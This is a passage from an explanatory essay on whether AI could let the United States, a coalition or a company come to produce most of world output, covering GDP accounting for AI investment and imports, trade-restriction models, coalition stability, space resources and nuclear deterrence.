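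Quarterly figures also vary too much to show a trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts American growth at 0.1 percent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth. The BEA first estimated growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 percent, then raised its estimate to 4.3 percent a month later. American growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, according to the economist James Hamilton in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), so 4.3 percent is fast but not extraordinary.

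### How much of American growth comes from AI spending

AI spending is growing fast. In the third quarter, US investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to first estimates (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

But GDP counts only what a country produces, and American companies import much of this equipment. Suppose a company building a data centre spends $60 million on foreign chips and servers and $40 million on American construction and installation. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP rises by only $40 million because statisticians subtract the $60 million of equipment made abroad. The subtraction doesn't mean that imports make the American economy smaller.

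In the third quarter, imports of AI equipment cancelled out most or all of AI investment's direct contribution to growth. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. Analysts at the firm Euler told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November that AI equipment imports had subtracted about 1.5 percentage points from growth. If both are right, the investment added about 1.5 points.

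That calculation leaves some things out. Chinn's investment figure excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs American workers. Some of the imports may have been bought early, because new tariffs on polysilicon products were due in December. AI has also pushed up share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, thinks this explains much of the growth in consumption, and warns that a fall in the stock market could reverse it.

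Baker also argues that AI is crowding out other investment. Construction of business buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and businesses in some places can't find construction workers. Prices of computers and related equipment, which had been falling, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. So some AI spending is buying fewer machines than it would have a year earlier, and some of the workers building data centres would otherwise be building other things.

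For now, much of the extra production is in the countries that make the equipment. The United States and China together account for more than three quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach's report on the IMF's October outlook. The IMF sees growth shifting between countries depending on how exposed they are to AI demand and to the energy shock from the war in the Middle East.

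### Spending and productivity

A data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if nobody ever uses it. AI raises productivity only when people use it to produce more with the same labour and equipment. A boom in AI spending is therefore weak evidence that AI is making an economy more productive.

Spending on data centres and the extra output they make possible also affect growth differently over time. If companies raise their spending on American-made data centres from $500 billion to $600 billion, GDP rises by $100 billion, or about 0.3 percent. If they spend $600 billion again the next year, that spending adds nothing to growth. But if the new data centres let other firms produce more, that gain remains after construction stops, and further improvements can add to it.

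The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, treats growth from investing in AI too much like growth from using it. The president's economists calculate that AI investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, but they don't mention any deduction for imported equipment. They use this figure as evidence against the lowest forecasts of AI's effect, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American GDP by 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

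This is a poor comparison. An annual rate of 1.3 percent over six months is a rise of about 0.65 percent, which is below even Acemoglu's lowest figure. His forecast also mainly covers the gains from using AI, while the White House figure measures the cost of building it.

The same economists acknowledge that productivity is the key question and that the answer will come late. They note that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. AI might spread faster than computers did because people can use it on equipment they already own, but a few quarters of GDP figures can't show whether it is.

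AI services are also still a small part of the economy. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the American AI sector's output was $251 billion in 2025. That is about 0.8 percent of that year's GDP. The sector would have to grow about sevenfold in a year to add 5 percent to GDP by itself. Its customers' productivity gains could be much larger than its own sales, but nobody has yet clearly seen those gains in national data.

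### What the White House economists measured

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, White House economists ask whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Their question is very close to Davidson's. The later chapter repeats it and compares countries on AI investment, performance and adoption. It ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third.

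Both documents come from the US government, which has a stake in the answer. They describe American AI dominance as the administration's aim, and the chapter ends with an account of the president's policies. Most of the data comes from outside researchers, but some of the comparisons are too favorable to the United States.

For example, the economists put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, a ratio of twelve to one. They also cite an estimate that China's public sector would spend $56 billion on AI in 2025. Adding that to China's private investment would reduce the ratio to less than two to one. This comparison is also flawed, because it mixes years and leaves out American public spending, but it does show that private investment alone greatly understates China's effort.

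The figure for computing capacity has a similar problem. The White House economists write that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. According to a note under their chart, the data covered only about 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. If the sample covered 15 percent, researchers had located about 11 percent of world capacity in the United States and didn't know where most of the rest was. The United States probably does have the largest share, given how much its companies spend, but the 74 percent figure applies only to the known clusters.

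The American lead is smaller in models. By 2024 the United States had developed 154 of the 331 AI systems trained with roughly as much computing power as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, or more. A Microsoft report found that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by only 11 months.

They also compare Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, with the G-7. Pax Silica members have grown by an average of 2.5 percent a year since late 2022, compared with 1.1 percent for the G-7. But the partnership dates only from 2025, so it can't explain most of that growth. Its members also include countries such as Qatar, whose economy depends on gas, and the United States is in both groups.

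None of these measures covers robots, factories or power stations, which largely determine how fast an automated economy can expand. China does better on these. Its output of industrial robots rose 29.1 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and high-tech manufacturing grew 14.3 percent, according to Xinhua. But its total fixed investment fell 7.2 percent, including drops of 20.6 percent in property development and 2.1 percent in manufacturing.

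The White House economists show that the United States leads in the things that might later produce faster growth, but they do not claim that a second divergence has begun. Their analysis excludes AI that could do all human tasks, although they mention an estimate that such AI would raise growth to 45 percent a year.

### Who uses AI

People use AI in far more places than companies build it. Anthropic's 2025 data, which the White House economists cite, showed the highest use of Claude per person in Israel and Singapore. The United States accounted for 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT, which is less than its share of world output at market exchange rates but more than its roughly 4 percent share of the world's population.

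So far, the clearest divergence in AI use is between the poorest countries and everyone else, which is not evidence that the United States is leaving other rich countries behind. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity. Microsoft research that the White House economists cite also points to unequal access to data centres, the internet and digital skills.

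Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its chatbot in China, so these data miss most Chinese users. Visits are also a poor measure of economic value, since a student asking for a recipe and a company automating its accounts can each count as one visit.

Estimates of the share of firms using AI also depend heavily on the question asked. About 10 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. Another source found that 45 percent of businesses paid for an AI subscription. Many firms evidently buy AI before they use it in production, which is one reason to expect a delay before AI affects productivity.

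If most of the computing capacity is in the United States but most users are elsewhere, American companies are in effect exporting AI. Paid use abroad adds to American GDP, and free use adds little.

### How far the present gap is from the one required

The next table shows how fast each economy would have to grow to produce half of world output, starting from its 2026 share at market exchange rates. It assumes that all other countries together grow by 2.7 percent a year and that relative prices and exchange rates don't change.

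| | Growth in 2026 | Growth needed to reach half in 20 years | Growth needed to reach half in 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 2.3% | 8.4% a year | 14.3% a year |
| China | 4.6% | 11.2% a year | 20.5% a year |
| European Union | 1.4% | 10.9% a year | 19.7% a year |

The United States would have to grow almost four times as fast as it is growing now to get there in 20 years. Even if it kept up its third-quarter pace of 4.3 percent, it would need about 70 years. China would take about as long at its present rate, if everyone else's growth also stayed the same, but China's growth has been slowing for years.

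The present figures don't rule out a much larger gap later. In Latham-Proença's central case, the leader's growth rate rises by about one percentage point a year, so after three years American growth would reach only about 5 percent, and the US share of world output would have risen by less than a percentage point. An early takeoff would therefore show up in growth rates well before shares of world output.

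The first serious sign that AI was pulling the American economy ahead would be growth of 5 percent or more a year for three years while the rest of the world stayed near its present rate. That alone would not be enough evidence, because the United States has grown that fast in earlier booms. Output per hour worked would also have to rise by 4 or 5 percent a year, compared with the roughly 2 percent rich countries have averaged since the Industrial Revolution. Growth that came mostly from more spending on data centres could end as soon as that spending levelled off.

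Industrial data could give an earlier warning. Robot production, electricity generation and chip output would all have to start doubling every few years in the same country. If imports made up a falling share of American AI equipment while investment kept rising, that would suggest that more of the machines that make machines were in the United States.

If the United States were on a path to producing half of world output in 20 years, its share would rise from 25.5 percent to almost 29 percent in the first three years. On a ten-year path, it would reach 32 percent in the same three years. A strong dollar could produce a similar rise, so the share would also have to rise at constant exchange rates to show that the American economy was pulling ahead.

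## What would a government have to do to gain and keep most of world output?

A government would have to get its country, or a coalition, past half of world output and then ban its own companies from making many of their most profitable foreign sales. To keep the lead permanently, it would probably also have to claim resources that nobody owns yet, mainly in space.

### Why half of world output matters

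In Davidson's equation, larger economies grow faster, and countries that trade freely with one another count as a single economy. The United States makes about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading freely with the other countries while they kept trading with one another, they would form a bloc three times its size. If the bloc starts out growing at 3 percent a year and the United States at 1 percent, the American share falls from 25 to 14 percent in 20 years and to less than 5 percent in 30. A country that starts with 60 percent gains share instead, reaching 74 percent after 30 years and 93 percent after 40.

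Forethought doubts that the United States could do better by bargaining with the other countries one at a time. A country that would shrink towards nothing if the talks failed can't demand much, and a deal that kept everyone's share constant would seem fair to all sides. The United States has traded with the rest of the world for a century without gaining a majority of world output.

The threshold is exactly half only if all countries have equally good technology and all those outside the United States trade with one another. If better AI tripled k for the United States alone, the American economy would grow as fast as the bloc from the start. If the other countries split into two equal blocs that didn't trade with each other, each would be only one and a half times as large as the United States.

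### Getting past half

A lead in AI could let a single country produce most of world output, but a short lead probably wouldn't be enough. To do so with a six-month lead, the United States would have to double its output about every four months.

Davidson thinks the most likely route is a coalition in which the United States and its allies extend today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The members he lists are the United States (25 percent of world output), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5), which together produce 50.5 percent. On those figures, the coalition would lose its majority if even Australia left. The IMF's wider group of advanced economies, with 58 percent, would keep its majority without Japan but not without the EU.

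China would find it harder to build a majority this way. If every country outside Davidson's American coalition joined a Chinese one, they would have 49.5 percent between them.

The allies may not want to join. Belfer Center's *Emerging Tech & American Isolationism* (2025) describes how American tariffs have forced longstanding trade partners to reconsider their economic reliance on the United States. According to the Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, governments in Europe and Asia are now discussing "AI sovereignty", which roughly means not becoming an economic hostage. They have some reason to worry, because when the American government briefly cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the order covered citizens of allied countries too.

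### Cutting trade suddenly or gradually

Forethought compares three paths for a country that already makes more than half of world output. With unrestricted trade, the country grows fast, but never faster than the rest of the world. If it ends trade suddenly, output falls everywhere, but the country then recovers and outgrows the others. If it ends trade gradually, its output never falls, but it grows more slowly than it would have with unrestricted trade. Davidson finds the gradual path especially plausible.

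The sudden path is risky because the leader might lose a larger share of its output than the others. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of its production and the rest of the world lost half, each side would end up with half of world output.

A gradual break could mean a large loss of potential output without anyone getting poorer. Suppose free trade would let every country grow at 30 percent a year, but the leader restricts trade so that it grows at 25 percent and the others at 10. After ten years, the leader's share of world output would have risen from 60 to 84 percent. Its output would be about a third lower than under free trade, but still nine times as high as at the start.

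Davidson thinks a government might accept such a loss, because growth would still be faster than ever before and the economy would soon recover the loss. But a gradual break also gives the other countries years to find new suppliers and copy what they can.

### Companies that want to sell

An American company that has designed a better robot can make money by selling the design abroad, even if the sale reduces America's future share of world output. Suppose a Korean manufacturer offers $1 billion for the design. The company has already paid for the research, so nearly all of this is profit. The manufacturer's engineers learn from the design, and other Korean firms then learn from those engineers without paying the American company.

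If the American government thinks the lost lead is worth $3 billion, it has to ban the sale or charge the buyer at least that much for a licence. The rest of the world together might be willing to pay $3 billion, but the Korean manufacturer has little reason to pay for what its competitors will learn. Davidson thinks a government could in principle charge other countries for this learning, but that it would take "a lot of very impressive coordination".

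Competition makes it harder for a government to stop its companies from selling abroad. If five American companies make similar robots and one refuses to sell to Korea, that company loses the sale and Korea buys from one of the other four. The government would therefore have to stop all five. It would also have to control remote access to AI, work in foreign factories and what researchers publish. Foreign customers could still turn to Chinese AI companies.

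The ban would reduce American output in the short run and might not raise it in the long run. Suppose that with free trade, world output eventually levels off at 1,000 units, of which the United States makes 250. If the ban lowered that final level to 400 but raised the American share to 90 percent, the United States would make 360. If the ban lowered it to 200, the same share would be only 180, and Americans would be permanently poorer than under free trade even though their country dominated the world economy.

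China's government might find it easier to overrule its companies. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser to President Biden, writes in *Foreign Affairs* that the Chinese state tolerates short-term inefficiency and huge misallocation of capital for long-term gains, and doesn't face voters who might want the money spent differently. So far, though, it has let Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, which a country trying to keep its techniques to itself would not do.

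### Who would make the effort

Davidson can imagine two kinds of group doing all this. One is the coalition described above, acting for ideological reasons or national security. The other is a small group that has seized power in the leading country. Such a group might already want to dominate the world, and it would need far fewer people's cooperation to block foreign sales, because obedient AI systems could run the government and much of the economy for it.

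An elected American government acting alone seems less likely to do it. Davidson points out that shutting other democracies out of trade, and making Americans poorer by doing so, would offend many people who value prosperity, freedom and democracy. A coalition of democracies would avoid part of this objection. However, a reader of Forethought's newsletter warned against contrasting the United States too sharply with authoritarian countries, given some of the Trump administration's actions.

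The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the world should try to prevent any one country from becoming hegemonic. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, he argues that even a democracy could well become autocratic once its economy and army no longer need people's labour. He suggests developing AGI through a multilateral project, or having other democracies expand their role in making chips. Either would give US allies more power to refuse an American plan, though he acknowledges that such steps could contribute to an arms race.

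### Could the winners split again?

A coalition that outgrew the rest of the world would set a precedent that could later hurt its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1 percent of world output. Any 51 of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the other 25. If the smallest possible majority broke away each time, the group would then shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. People who foresaw this might prefer that no group outgrow the others in the first place.

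Foresight might only change the size of the winning group, though. A group of two equal members is stable because neither has a majority, but in a group of three, two can exclude the third. A group of four is stable if nobody will join a group that would later drop them, because any three who excluded the fourth could then split two against one. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are stable. So 64 of the 100 people could exclude the other 36 without fear of being excluded later themselves.

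The danger is more obvious among real countries because their economies differ in size. In Davidson's coalition, the United States has 25 percent of world output and its allies together have 25.5 percent. If AI raised American output slightly faster than theirs, the United States would have more than half of the coalition's output and could outgrow the allies as well.

Forethought gives four reasons why the fear of a precedent might not stop anyone:

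- The members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely.
- A shared ideology such as democracy might hold the coalition together, if no smaller group could unite around anything as motivating.
- AI might let the members make binding promises never to split again.
- If a single country outgrew the world, its government could stop half of its economy from breaking away.

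Davidson finds the arguments from ideology and government power especially compelling. But he considers a coalition the most likely case, and the argument from government power doesn't apply to a coalition because it has no common government. The allies would most need the binding promises, but nobody has yet shown how those would work.

The argument from government power has a weakness even within one country. A commenter on the essay pointed out that governments get much of their power to resist elites from the population. If wealth became far more concentrated and most people were poor, the owners of AI might change who belongs to the winning group to suit themselves. A smaller group could also keep secrets more easily.

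### Making a lead permanent

A leader could claim unowned resources while it was still ahead, to stop followers from catching up once growth levelled off. Davidson mentions solar energy in space, the high seas and patents.

Such claims could preserve a lead without creating one, since a country with 25 percent of world output that took a proportional share of energy would still have 25 percent. To become dominant this way, a country would have to take much more than its proportional share, and its rivals would have good reason to stop it. Davidson suggests that the leading country might dissuade them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

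Jordan Stone argues in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, that whoever starts first might take nearly everything. He considers a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. Robots would build the panels from asteroids, and the panels would power more mining. In his model, the panels' total area grows about 80-fold in the first four years. If the first country spent $500 million to start, a rival that began four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Panels closer to the Sun could also shade the ones behind them.

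A rival could spend the $40 billion more easily if economies on Earth were also booming. If its output doubled every year, it would be 16 times as rich after four years, so catching up would take only five times the share of output that the first country spent. One commenter doubted that such a gap would arise, because anyone with self-replicating machines would start using them at once. Another compared today's space technology to a medieval blacksmith's workshop next to a modern battery factory. Davidson guessed that a country could grow enough on Earth to become dominant without going to space, in which case it is unclear how much the later race would add.

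The United States would start such a race well ahead. SpaceX has launched more than 80 percent of the mass put into orbit each year since 2023, according to its share prospectus, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026). In a November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Davidson and his former colleague Avi Parrack discuss how SpaceX's Starship rocket could raise the American share of launch capacity to around 99 percent. They also consider whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might respond by jamming, hacking or attacking launch sites. A leader that locked out its rivals would no longer be getting ahead through growth alone.

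### What space law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets every country explore and use space but forbids any country to claim sovereignty over it. American law lets companies own what they mine there, but the National Space Society's *NSS COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025) notes that governments disagree about whether such laws are compatible with the treaty. Stone thinks a country could legally build a Dyson swarm today. The country could then use most of the Sun's light without formally owning any part of space.

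New rules on space resources are coming slowly. *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) sets out a United Nations working group's proposals. Disputed words are still in brackets, including "exclusively" in a passage on the peaceful use of space. The group was still discussing the draft in 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. At the same session, the American delegation said no further binding agreements were needed, while the Czech delegation wanted any future framework to keep the ban on appropriation and the sharing of benefits at its centre.

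In the meantime, what countries do in space may shape the law. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers* (2026) warns that if China industrialised the Moon first, it could set the legal precedents for everyone who came later. Presumably the United States could do the same if it were first.

### Could a single company do it?

A company could in principle outgrow the world, and it would find it easier than a country would to stop its own people from making sales that help its rivals. Davidson thinks it would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to accumulate more than the $400 trillion of physical capital that everyone else owns. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled yearly, as Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion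 by then.

He later judged that a lead of about six months and $250 billion of capital would be more realistic. To reach $400 trillion in that time, the company would have to double its capital about every 17 days. He thought this might become possible after AI software had improved enormously, but he would still bet against it.

The company's own government would also have strong security reasons to step in, but this might be difficult if the government depended on the company. A working paper described by the University of Cambridge (2026) compares SpaceX to the East India Company, which ruled parts of India for a century. When President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts in 2025, Elon Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carried American astronauts to the International Space Station.

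### What output can't buy

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected to Davidson that a larger economy doesn't let a country dominate rivals that have nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will on either, because both could threaten a nuclear attack over anything they cared about enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he noted that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine.

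Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this and gave two answers. First, a country that controlled nearly all the resources in space would dominate the long-run future even if Russia and North Korea stayed independent on Earth. Second, a country with such a large economic lead would probably gain a technological lead big enough to remove its rivals' ability to strike back. Pimpale (2026) also argues that a large lead in AI could undermine deterrence, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. But a country that tried to disarm its nuclear rivals would give up the peaceful route that Davidson set out to examine, and the rivals might attack before it was ready.
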